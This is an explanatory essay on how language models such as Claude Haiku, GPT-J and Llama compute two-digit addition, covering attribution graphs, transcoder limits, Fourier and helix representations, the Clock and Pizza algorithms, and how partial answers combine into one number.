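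The constraint also applies to approximate size. One feature could directly represent "the sum is over 90", because larger operands would push its total higher, but it could not represent a narrow band around 92. The neuron could not detect the band from 150 to 180 for the same reason. This is a reason to expect lookup steps such as "about 36 + about 60" in the magnitude pathway too.

The argument shows that some intermediate step must combine the operands if information about them arrives separately, but not that this step has to be a table. Haiku might combine the operands in another way that the transcoder can only express as a set of lookup entries, because its features are all sums with a threshold. The constraint also doesn't apply to the Llama models, whose neurons can multiply as well as add.

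### What happens when one pathway is suppressed

The graph describes the copy, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They set the activity of one group of features at a time to the negative of its original value and measured the effect on later groups and on the answer, keeping the attention patterns fixed.

Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the rest of the ones-digit pathway, including "_6 + _9", "ends in 5" and "ends in 95", but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, but the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give, as if the model had used the ending of 59 twice.

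By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should make Haiku use the ending of 36 twice. Since 6 + 6 is 12, the answer should be 92, but Haiku's output was 91.

Ameisen and colleagues advise caution about such "numerology". A last digit picked at random would fit the doubling explanation one time in ten, so one success in two attempts is weak evidence for it. The evidence for two separate pathways is better, because losing information about the last digit changed little besides that digit, and both wrong answers stayed in the nineties.

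Conversely, suppressing the features for the operands' rough size weakened the low-precision lookup features, the "near 92" feature, and the later features that depend on them. It did not affect the ones-digit pathway.

Two further tests targeted later steps. Suppressing "_6 + _9" spread the model's preference over a range of about five numbers instead of concentrating it on 95. Suppressing "ends in 95" spread it over a wider band, which Ameisen and colleagues suggest may come from the "near 92" features. The model seems to retain the sum's approximate size after losing its exact ending.

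With attention fixed, suppressing a feature will almost certainly weaken the features it feeds directly, because the method treats that link as linear. The weakening of "_6 + _9" is therefore weak evidence. Effects several steps further on are a stronger test, and Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. By that standard, the answers 98 and 91 matter more than any change in the diagram.

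The researchers also often needed strong interventions to change an answer, pushing features below zero because switching them off had too little effect. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. They typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. However, they chose their labels and groupings before measuring the results, so convenient grouping is a less likely explanation for what they found.

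### Connections across all the sums

A graph of 36 + 59 might describe a peculiarity of that one sum. To check, Ameisen and colleagues examined weights between features that do not depend on the prompt. For two features *s* and *t*, they add up the vectors that *s* writes to the layers before *t*, and measure how well the total matches what *t* reads:

V(*s*→*t*) = (sum of the vectors *s* writes before *t*) · (reading weights of *t*)

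The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. If V is large and positive, an active *s* pushes *t* towards firing.

These weights are hard to interpret across the whole model. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features that are never active together may still have a large weight between them that has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference, and they reduced it by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums.

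The connections in the graph for 36 + 59 are part of a wider pattern in Haiku. The "_6 + _9" feature feeds features used for 95 and also features for sums ending in 15, 25, 35 and so on. The "add a number ending in 9" feature also feeds other lookup-table features, such as "_9 + _9" and "_0 + _9". The "ends in 5" feature receives input from many lookup-table features. In the magnitude pathway, "about 36 + about 60" receives input from both "add a number near 57", which is active for this sum, and "add a number near 62".

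Ameisen and colleagues also published an interactive map of 2,931 features that are prominent on two-digit addition in a smaller, 18-layer research model. That model gets 98.6 per cent of the sums right and has the same families of features, though they are less precise. The researchers could interpret most of the connections between addition features by comparing the operand plots of the two features each connection links.

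They describe the result as a move from a "bag of heuristics" to a "graph of heuristics". Nikankin and colleagues had found many of the same rules. The weights also show the order in which the rules act and at least one way a component can come to respond to the result of a sum. But the weights cover only direct links through the residual stream at one position, so they leave out the attention links that carry information about 36 to the "=" sign.

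### How much of Haiku the graph captures

The copy for 36 + 59 gives the right answer by design, because the researchers add back the transcoder's errors. Ameisen and colleagues ran a stricter test on the 18-layer model by leaving out that correction. With their largest transcoder, the copy predicted the same next token as the original in about half of cases. The test was demanding because it used varied text and excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence. The result shows how much error the correction can hide, although it doesn't establish how well the transcoder would do on sums.

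The imitation is also less accurate for Haiku, with an average reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the smaller 18-layer model. In a graph, the part the imitation fails to reproduce appears as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained.

A copy of a model could match its MLP outputs perfectly and still compute them in a different way. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its copy in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers. This is a concern for a chain as long as the one from "ends in 6" to 95, so the direct interventions in Haiku are especially important.

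The cross-layer transcoder may hide steps, because one feature can write to many later layers and so skip stages that the model actually goes through. On a prompt about capital cities, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a path of seven successive features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version reduced them all to features in the first layer. This makes graphs easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it could misrepresent the model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argues that such a transcoder could make genuine multi-step reasoning look like lookup. The central step in the addition graph is a lookup table, so this problem may apply there. The parallelogram constraint guarantees at least one step between the operands and the sum, but there could be several.

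The researchers made some of the simplifications themselves. They grouped the features in the diagram by judgement, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. They also left out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as ones that signal a maths problem. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

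Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended to 36, only that information moved from 36 to the "=" sign. This may be a fairly small omission for a bare sum, since earlier studies suggest that attention mainly delivers the operands. It would matter more in a word problem, where the model has to select which numbers to add. A later post on Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a way to add the contributions of individual attention heads to the graph, but leaves many questions about attention open.

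### Evidence from open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku's weights, so independent checks have to use other models. Arora and colleagues looked for the same kinds of addition feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using its own neurons instead of a transcoder. For each of the 10,000 sums, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer, then measured how well that contribution separated, for example, sums ending in 5 from all others. Their measure is the chance that a neuron's contribution is higher for a randomly chosen sum ending in 5 than for a randomly chosen sum with a different last digit. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and values near 0 or 1 mean almost perfect separation.

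Every possible last digit had at least one neuron with a value of 0.9 or more, and the best neuron for sums ending in 5 reached 0.995. As a control, the researchers searched for neurons that track remainders on division by other numbers. Apart from 10, only 2 and 5 produced convincing examples. For numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the values stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. This makes it unlikely that the search would have found a neuron for whatever pattern was chosen. The labelling of heuristic neurons had no such check.

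Neurons for the tens digit were noisier. Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may instead track the approximate size of the sum, which would fit the magnitude pathway in Haiku. These results support the final part of both pathways, where features describe the sum. They do not test the preceding step, because the search did not include lookup-table features. Llama may have less need for that step, since its neurons can multiply.

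In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question how much transcoders add to the neurons they replace. They examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features closely match a single neuron, both in what they read and in what they write. In late layers, such features account for around half of all feature activity. They also tend to reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start, while other features vary more.

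Shabalin and Piotrowski also present case studies in which behaviours that earlier work explained using either transcoders or neurons appear in both. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoder features on all their measures, but Shabalin and Piotrowski report that a small trained correction lets neurons reproduce a model's predictions better than transcoders do. If that holds for Haiku, some of its addition features may be neurons, which would make them more trustworthy, while features that match no neuron would need more checking.

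Other groups have rebuilt the tracing method. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies it to number comparison in GPT-2. A joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reports that work on small open models has reproduced many of the original findings. It also reports that error nodes are often so common that they block the tracing of important circuits.

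In the same review, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen, the first author of *Circuit Tracing*, note that an attribution graph shows how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes *x* + *y*. A transcoder is trained to preserve information but not its geometry, so it can "shatter" a regular structure into many separate features. Their example is the helix on which, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, language models represent numbers. Attribution graphs of addition show lookup-table features instead. The entry "_6 + _9" could therefore be one fragment of a smoother computation that covers every pair of digits.

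## Is there a single trigonometric algorithm beneath the heuristics?

A smoother computation beneath the heuristics could store numbers as positions on circles and add them by adding their angles. There is good evidence that language models place numbers on circles and use those positions in sums. It is less clear how they combine two positions into a third, and some features in Haiku don't fit the circular picture at all.

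### Numbers as positions on circles

A clock face is a circle of period 12, on which 3:00 and 15:00 share a position. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 236 share a position because they end in the same digit. In general, a number *n* sits on a circle of period T at this angle:

angle = 360° × *n* ÷ T

A network can store the angle as two values, its cosine and its sine. Each value rises and falls in a regular wave as *n* increases, and this is what researchers mean by a Fourier feature. To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles on each circle:

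| Period | 36 | 59 | 95 | Gap between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | 72° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 36° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 3.6° |

On the circle of period 10, for instance, 216° + 324° = 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of every number ending in 5.

The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 all repeat every ten numbers, so they can determine the last digit but cannot distinguish 95 from 85. The circle of period 100 can distinguish them, but neighbouring numbers are so close together on it that a little noise would turn 95 into 94. A model therefore benefits from having both kinds of circle.

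One way to read the answer off the circles is to give each candidate *c* a score that adds up one wave per circle. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, model the output of small networks with a sum of this form:

score(*c*) = sum over all T of cos(360° × (*a* + *b* − *c*) ÷ T)

With the four periods in the table, 95 scores 4, the highest possible. Its neighbour 94 scores only about 1.1, mostly because it has the wrong parity. The numbers 85 and 105 score about 3.8 because they match 95 on every circle except the one with period 100.

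### Approximation and classification in GPT-2 XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to general language models. They further trained GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights, on addition questions with operands up to 260. It then answered 99.74 per cent of unseen questions correctly.

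Their main example is "Put together 15 and 93", with the answer 108. They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention layer and each MLP, and found two kinds of contribution. Some components raised the logits of all numbers near 108, which the researchers call approximation. Others raised the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2, which they call classification. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the logits of even numbers. Across the test questions, the model's leading candidate between layers 20 and 30 was usually wrong but often within ten of the answer.

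A list of logits, one for each number, can be rewritten as a sum of waves. Among the short waves, those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. On whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every 5, so it sharpens the period-5 pattern. For 15 + 93, the sum of the five largest waves was enough to pick out 108.

To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the components' outputs. They treated periods up to about 10 as short and the rest as long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that remained:

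| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.12 | 35.89 | 5.94 |
| Short | 78.36 | 98.10 | 27.08 |

Without long waves from the MLPs, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 while getting the last digit right. Without short waves from attention, it missed by less than 6. This is much the same as the division between the magnitude and ones-digit pathways in Haiku.

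Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate and attention layers mainly classify. The results for long waves support this well, but those for short waves are less clear. Removing short waves lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points when done only in attention, by under 2 when done only in the MLPs, and by 73 when done in both. The MLPs must therefore carry considerable information about the last digit, which can make up for much of what attention loses. The filter also removes only what would appear as a wave in the final comparison. An MLP could still compute the last digit in another form, which a later attention layer then expresses as a wave. This would fit the earlier evidence that MLPs do most of the adding.

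The mechanism does not seem to depend on the extra training. Zhou and colleagues found waves with the same periods in the outputs of GPT-J and Phi-2, which were given only four worked examples in the prompt. By contrast, a GPT-2 XL model trained only on addition developed no strong short waves.

### Why a wave is not yet an algorithm

Finding waves in a network doesn't show that the network can use them. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares all four of the 2024 paper's authors, makes this point. It found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every kind of language model it examined, and in older word representations such as GloVe. The peaks even appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

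The team then trained several networks of about 300 million weights on the same text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 peak in its number representations than a transformer did. But a linear classifier did no better than chance at identifying a number's last digit from the LSTM's representations. It scored 85 on the transformer's, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

The reason is that a peak reflects how far apart the averages of the ten groups of numbers (those ending in 0, those ending in 1 and so on) are, but not how spread out each group is. Suppose a network places each number from 0 to 99 on a line, at the position given by its last digit plus B times its tens digit. If B is 0.01, all the numbers ending in 6 lie between 6.00 and 6.09, and the groups are easy to separate. If B is 1, then 36, 27, 45 and 90 all land on 9. The averages of neighbouring groups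 are 1 apart in both cases, so the peak is equally strong. Fu and colleagues prove that, in general, a peak is necessary for this kind of classification but not sufficient.

Language models with between 124 million and 671 billion weights did pass the classifier test almost perfectly for periods 2, 5 and 10, so they contain the information in a usable form. To find out whether a model uses it to add, researchers need interventions such as the filters, or a stricter kind in which they replace the model's own representation with a formula.

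### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark carried out this stricter test on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers below 100. They propose that the residual stream at an operand *a* is approximately:

helix(*a*) = C × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

Here 2π is a full turn in radians, and C is a table of weights fitted to the model's activity. The first of the nine entries grows steadily with *a*, and the other eight trace four circles. One circle combined with a steady rise makes a coil, hence the name. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in GPT-J's activity, but the researchers chose 100 partly because people count in tens.

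They tested the formula by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first operand, replaced the stream at that token with the formula's version of the right one, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. They compared this with several other replacements:

| What replaced the stream at the first operand | Rise in the right answer's logit, at the best layer |
|---|---|
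| The model's real activity for that number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the steady rise | 6.83 |
| Nine PCA directions | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine powers of *a* | 3.09 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the activity varies most. The helix does better with the same number of dimensions, so it captures something more relevant to addition than variation alone. It also beat PCA on numbers left out of the fitting, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. These controls make it unlikely that the formula works only because it is flexible. Removing the helix from the stream harmed addition about as much as removing the whole stream at that layer.

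The helix, however, captures only part of the information GPT-J holds about a number. In multiplication by 1.5, the helix raised the correct answer's logit by 5.16, while PCA raised it by 6.65. PCA also did better on whole-number division and on solving a simple equation.

### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J gets from the operands to the answer. Twenty of its 448 attention heads supply about 84 per cent of the total effect. Eleven of these, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the "=" sign. MLPs 14 to 18 use these copies to build helix(*a* + *b*), the same formula applied to the sum. MLPs 19 to 27 use this new helix to raise the logit of the answer, with help from five heads, mostly in late layers. The remaining four heads do a mix of these jobs.

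The evidence for this division comes from patching the MLPs. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for the sum describes their outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect passes through later components. From layer 19 on, the fit worsens, and more of the effect goes straight to the logits. At some layers, patching the nine-part helix for the sum into the residual stream at "=" worked better than patching in 27 PCA directions.

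The same change at layer 19 shows up in single neurons. About 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) are enough to get 80 per cent of the test sums right, with the rest set to their averages. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the total input of each important neuron with straight lines and waves:

input = sum over *t* = *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* of [*kt* + sum over all T of *m* cos(2π(*t* − *d*)/T)]

The fitted values *k*, *m* and *d* can differ for each term, so each neuron has 27. Replacing the real inputs with these fits preserved about 75 per cent of the neurons' performance. The fits rely mainly on waves in *a* and *b* separately before layer 19, and mainly on waves in *a* + *b* later. But the formula already includes the sum, so a good fit can show that a neuron responds to the sum without showing how the model computed it.

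Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models add with circles rather than a line because a line leaves too little room for error. The line they fitted to GPT-J's number representations matched them closely (an R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect), but adding positions along it gave the right answer to fewer than 20 per cent of sums with answers below 100. GPT-J itself gets more than 80 per cent of these right.

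### Clock and Pizza

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole procedure the Clock algorithm. Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, and others later named it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how that network adds angles on several circles at once, each turning at a different speed.

The difficulty is that the network stores cosines and sines rather than the angles themselves. It can get the new pair from the old ones with two standard identities:

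cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

On the circle of period 10, 36 is at 216°, with a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of −0.588. The number 59 is at 324°, with a cosine of 0.809 and a sine of −0.588. The new cosine is therefore:

(−0.809 × 0.809) − (−0.588 × −0.588) = −0.654 − 0.346 = −1

The new sine is 0. A cosine of −1 and a sine of 0 correspond to an angle of 180°, so the sum ends in 5.

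Every term in the identities multiplies a value from one operand by a value from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J does something equivalent, but they could not isolate the multiplication in the model, and they note that Nanda and colleagues could not either. This is the largest gap in their account, because GPT-J's neurons add their inputs and cannot multiply them directly.

The Pizza algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues described in 2023, starts without any multiplication. It simply adds the two pairs of coordinates. For 36 and 59 this gives:

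(−0.809 + 0.809, −0.588 − 0.588) = (0, −1.176)

This point lies at 270°, halfway between 216° and 324°. The network still has to double this average to get 540°, which is again equivalent to 180°. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite an analysis in which the MLP of a small network does this doubling by a form of numerical integration. The method fails if the numbers end in 1 and 6, because they are on opposite sides of the circle and their coordinates cancel out. For that pair, the network needs another circle, such as the one with period 5, where 1 and 6 share a position.

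Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that Clock and Pizza, which originally looked like different algorithms, are the same one. They trained hundreds of small networks to add modulo 59, some with the kind of attention associated with Clock and others with the kind associated with Pizza. Both kinds of network produced nearly the same flat disc of points in their first layer, the shape that results from adding coordinates. A published network that earlier researchers had classified as a Clock did too. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in such networks.

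McCracken and colleagues also describe the two as versions of one more abstract method, and compare them to a single search procedure written with different data structures. They liken the method to the Chinese remainder theorem, under which a few remainders can determine a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron supports a group of answers that are *close* to having the right remainder, and the overlap of enough groups singles out one answer.

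These studies cover only small networks trained on modular addition. If their findings carry over to GPT-J, its MLPs may well build the helix for the sum by a method closer to the Pizza algorithm than to the trigonometric identities. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching results would look much the same either way, since they show only which representations the MLPs take in and produce.

### A small group of neurons in Llama

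Unlike GPT-J's neurons, Llama's can multiply two weighted sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the step that combines the operands in Llama-3.1-8B. They used plain addition problems and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?"

They searched for a few directions in the residual stream that hold the result, and checked that swapping these directions between prompts changed the answer as predicted. The result appeared after the MLP in layer 18. They then picked out the neurons in that MLP that write most strongly to those directions. For addition there were only 28, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others in the layer to zero instead reduced it to 86 per cent.

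Each of the 28 neurons responds in cycles with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases, and writes to a circle with the same period. Neurons that share a period each contribute an arrow whose length depends on how strongly the neuron fires, and together the arrows point at the answer on that circle. For the question about four hours after 18:00, they point close to the position of 22 on the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20.

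One of the neurons responds to odd sums and another to even sums. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only these two on the questions about months, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. This is expected, because adjacent numbers are harder to tell apart without the circle of period 2.

About 17 of the 28 neurons seem suited to the multiplication that the Clock requires. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, one of each neuron's two weighted sums responds to the starting point and the other to the number being added. For example, one neuron multiplies two signals, one for hours divisible by five and one for offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The trigonometric identities require products of this kind, but Feucht and colleagues did not show that the neurons implement those identities.

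The evidence is weaker for plain addition, where both weighted sums of all 28 neurons respond to a mixture of the two operands. Swapping a single operand just before this MLP also worked only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with more than 95 per cent on the other tasks. Llama may have partly combined the operands in an earlier layer.

These findings may also help explain why patching in the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that Llama's multiplying neurons might have led it to other algorithms. The findings from layer 18 suggest that Llama might use circles too, but combine them differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix also left out periods 20 and 50, which could account for some of the poor fit. But Feucht and colleagues had to exaggerate the circles tenfold to steer the model towards a chosen answer,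 which suggests that something else also influences the result.

### Rivals, or two descriptions of one mechanism?

A wave becomes a heuristic as soon as a neuron applies a threshold to it. Three made-up neurons show how this works, with *s* standing for the sum:

| Input to the neuron | Fires above | Sums that make it fire |
|---|---|---|
| cos(360° × (*s* − 5) ÷ 10) | 0.9 | Those ending in 5 |
| cos(360° × (*s* − 95) ÷ 100) | 0.95 | 90 to 100, and again from 190 |
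| cos(360° × (*a* − 6) ÷ 10) + cos(360° × (*b* − 9) ÷ 10) | 1.9 | Those of the form _6 + _9 |

The first is a remainder rule and the second is close to a range rule. Nikankin and colleagues found both types in Llama. The third behaves like the lookup-table feature in Haiku. Its input reaches 2 when the operands end in 6 and 9, and no other pair of endings gets above 1.81. McCracken and colleagues find the same type of neuron in the first layer of small networks, where each neuron's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. So a neuron can be part of a trigonometric method even if a researcher looking at neurons one at a time would see only a lookup table.

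Ablation cannot distinguish the two accounts, because removing a neuron that belongs to a circle would also mainly harm the sums that fit that neuron's rule. Other results are easier to explain with circles than with independent rules. Du and colleagues' edits to the last digit worked far better from 8 to 7, which are neighbours on a circle of period 10, than from 9 to 4, which are exactly opposite. The remainders for which Arora and colleagues found convincing neurons are those on division by 2, 5 and 10. The circles predict these remainders, whereas unrelated rules could just as easily have included division by 3 or 7. The 28 neurons in layer 18 are too few to hold a separate entry for each of the hundred pairs of last digits, although earlier layers might do some of that work.

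Ameisen and colleagues describe the features they found in Haiku as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method, and some of their operand plots resemble those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons. They also accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in Haiku where discrete features and a continuous curve both describe the same representation. To decide where to break a line of text, Haiku tracks how many characters the line contains. The counts lie along a smooth curve, and separate features each cover a stretch of it. Line breaking is a different task from addition, but this result shows that finding discrete features in Haiku does not rule out a continuous representation underneath.

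Some of Haiku's addition features don't fit this description. Ameisen and colleagues found important ones for numbers that *start* with certain digits, such as 9 or 95. The numbers below 1,000 that start with 9 are 9 itself, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999, which do not recur at any fixed interval. Four circles and a straight line cannot produce this pattern, although adding up enough waves could approximate it, as it could any pattern. Another feature promotes "simple" numbers: small ones, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. These features seem to reflect how people write and use numbers, which training on text would encourage a model to learn.

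For last digits, the heuristics and the circles are probably two descriptions of the same mechanism, and the circles explain more with fewer assumptions. This doesn't show that the Clock is the only algorithm involved, as Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge. To establish that GPT-J adds using a single trigonometric algorithm, someone would have to show how it turns two helices into a third and explain the features for leading digits without a separate mechanism.

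## How do partial answers combine into one number, and when do they fail?

Heuristics and circles both give a model partial information about a sum. To write 95, the model has to use that information to choose among hundreds of numbers. It does much of this by adding scores, which works well as long as the partial answers are accurate enough.

### Why the scores add

Each candidate number *n* gets a score that is a sum of contributions from separate components, because the residual stream is itself a sum:

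score(*n*) = u(*n*) · (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …) = u(*n*) · c₁ + u(*n*) · c₂ + u(*n*) · c₃ + …

Here u(*n*) is the vector that the model stores for *n*, and each c is what one component wrote to the stream at the "=" sign. The rescaling step before the final comparison multiplies all the scores by roughly the same factor, so it can change the model's confidence but not which number has the highest score.

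A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of *n* = e^score(*n*) ÷ (sum of e^score over all candidates)

Because the scores are exponents, adding points to a number multiplies its odds. Four extra points multiply its odds by e⁴, or about 55, relative to numbers that gain nothing.

This covers only a component's direct contribution. A component can also affect the answer through later layers that read its output, and these indirect effects don't necessarily add together. For instance, the MLPs that build GPT-J's representation of the sum affect the answer mostly indirectly.

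### An invented example

Suppose that the magnitude pathway favours numbers near 92, and the ones-digit pathway adds four points to every number ending in 5. These figures are invented and do not come from any model:

score(*n*) = −(*n* − 92)² ÷ (2*s*²), plus 4 if *n* ends in 5

The value *s* sets how vague the estimate of size is. The table gives the probabilities of three candidates when the model chooses among all the numbers from 0 to 999:

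| Contributions present | 85 | 92 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude only, *s* = 3 | 0.9% | 13.3% | 8.1% |
| Magnitude only, *s* = 5 | 3.0% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Ones digit only | 0.9% | under 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Both, *s* = 3 | 8.2% | 2.3% | 76.0% |
| Both, *s* = 5 | 25.8% | 1.3% | 57.4% |

Alone, the magnitude pathway gives the most weight to 92, and the ones-digit pathway gives equal weight to 95, 15 and 985. Together, they give 95 clearly more weight than any other number.

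The main alternative to 95 is 85, and a stronger ones-digit signal cannot separate them because both numbers receive it. However many points the ones-digit pathway adds, the probability of 95 cannot exceed about 67 per cent with *s* = 5, or about 90 per cent with *s* = 3.

A vague estimate of size allows the last digit to correct an error in it. The estimate here is off by three, and if it were more precise, with *s* = 1, the model would choose 92, at 32 per cent, over 95, at 20 per cent.

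### How far off the estimate can be

Any whole number can be written as 10*q* + *r*, where *r* is its last digit. If the model knows *r* and has an estimate *m* of the whole sum, it can find *q* by rounding:

*q* = (*m* − *r*) ÷ 10, rounded to the nearest whole number

For *m* = 92 and *r* = 5, this gives 8.7, which rounds to 9, so the sum is 95. An estimate of 89 would give 8.4, which rounds to 8, and the answer would be 85. The method works only if the estimate is off by less than 5. An error of exactly 5 produces a tie, and with a larger error the model gets the last digit right but misses the sum by a multiple of ten. GPT-2 XL often made this kind of mistake when Zhou and colleagues removed the long waves from its MLPs.

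Llama-3.1-8B may have a related problem. When Feucht and colleagues left only 28 addition neurons working in layer 18, the model made most of its errors on larger numbers. They suggest that the set was missing neurons with longer periods, which would help distinguish numbers that end in the same digits.

A model could in principle identify a sum from remainders alone, without estimating its size. The Chinese remainder theorem states that if no two divisors share a common factor greater than 1, every number from 0 up to one less than their product has a different set of remainders. Remainders on division by 2 and 5 therefore determine only the last digit. For example, an odd multiple of 5 must end in 5. Two numbers below 100 can add up to anything from 0 to 198, so the model would need more divisors. The divisors 3, 7 and 10 would be enough, because their product is 210. For example, 95 leaves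 remainders of 2, 4 and 5, and no other number below 210 leaves the same three.

Arora and colleagues found no neurons in Llama that convincingly track remainders after division by 3 or 7. Llama seems to use its estimate of size instead of these extra remainders.

Small networks trained on modular addition come closer to using remainders alone, although each of their waves supports answers that are only near the right remainder. McCracken and colleagues prove how many waves such a network needs. Suppose there are *n* possible answers, and each answer's score is the sum of *k* waves with randomly chosen frequencies. All the waves peak at the right answer, so it scores *k*. With probability at least ρ, it leads every wrong answer by more than δ*k* if:

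*k* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 90 per cent chance of a lead of at least half the maximum score, the formula requires 15 waves for 100 possible answers and 21 for 1,000. Language models don't benefit fully from this slow growth because their frequencies are far from random, and several carry information only about the last digit.

If a model has separate signals for different remainders, one may stay correct when another is wrong. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found a possible example when they tested several small models on 16,991 multiplications. When small Qwen models got one of the lower digits wrong, the digit they wrote was usually still odd or even as it should have been. A wrong digit picked at random would be correctly odd or even only four times in nine.

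We would expect this if the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. The evidence is weaker for the ones column, because a product is odd only when both numbers are odd, so a model could often get the parity right there just by usually ending its answers in an even digit.

### Adding, joint features and suppression

Two pathways can also combine before the final comparison. In Haiku, "near 92" and "ends in 5" both feed a later feature for sums ending in 95. If that feature needs both inputs, removing either one should remove the feature's whole contribution.

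An experiment can distinguish this from plain addition by removing two components separately and then together. Suppose that A and B are responsible for four points of the score of 95. The table shows how many points the answer would lose in three invented cases:

| How A and B support 95 | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 2 points directly | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A later feature adds 4 points if both are active | 4 | 4 | 4 |
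| A later feature adds 4 points if either is active | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The separate losses add up to the joint loss only in the first case. Their sum is larger than the joint loss in the second case and smaller in the third, where A and B are backups for each other.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, made this comparison systematically, though with factual questions. One question led from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons in a small model and, for all 4,096 subsets of them, replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on a simpler question. In the *Lion King* case, the simpler question's answer was Simba, and Yavuz measured how far Scar's lead over Simba fell with each replacement.

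In the three models tested, adding up the effects of single neurons and scaling down the total accounted for most of the variation between subsets of neurons (R² between 0.84 and 0.90). The total had to be scaled down because the combined effect of neurons was only about 80 per cent of the sum of their separate effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons departed clearly from simple addition. Adding separate effects is therefore a good first approximation for the questions tested, but arithmetic may depend more on joint features.

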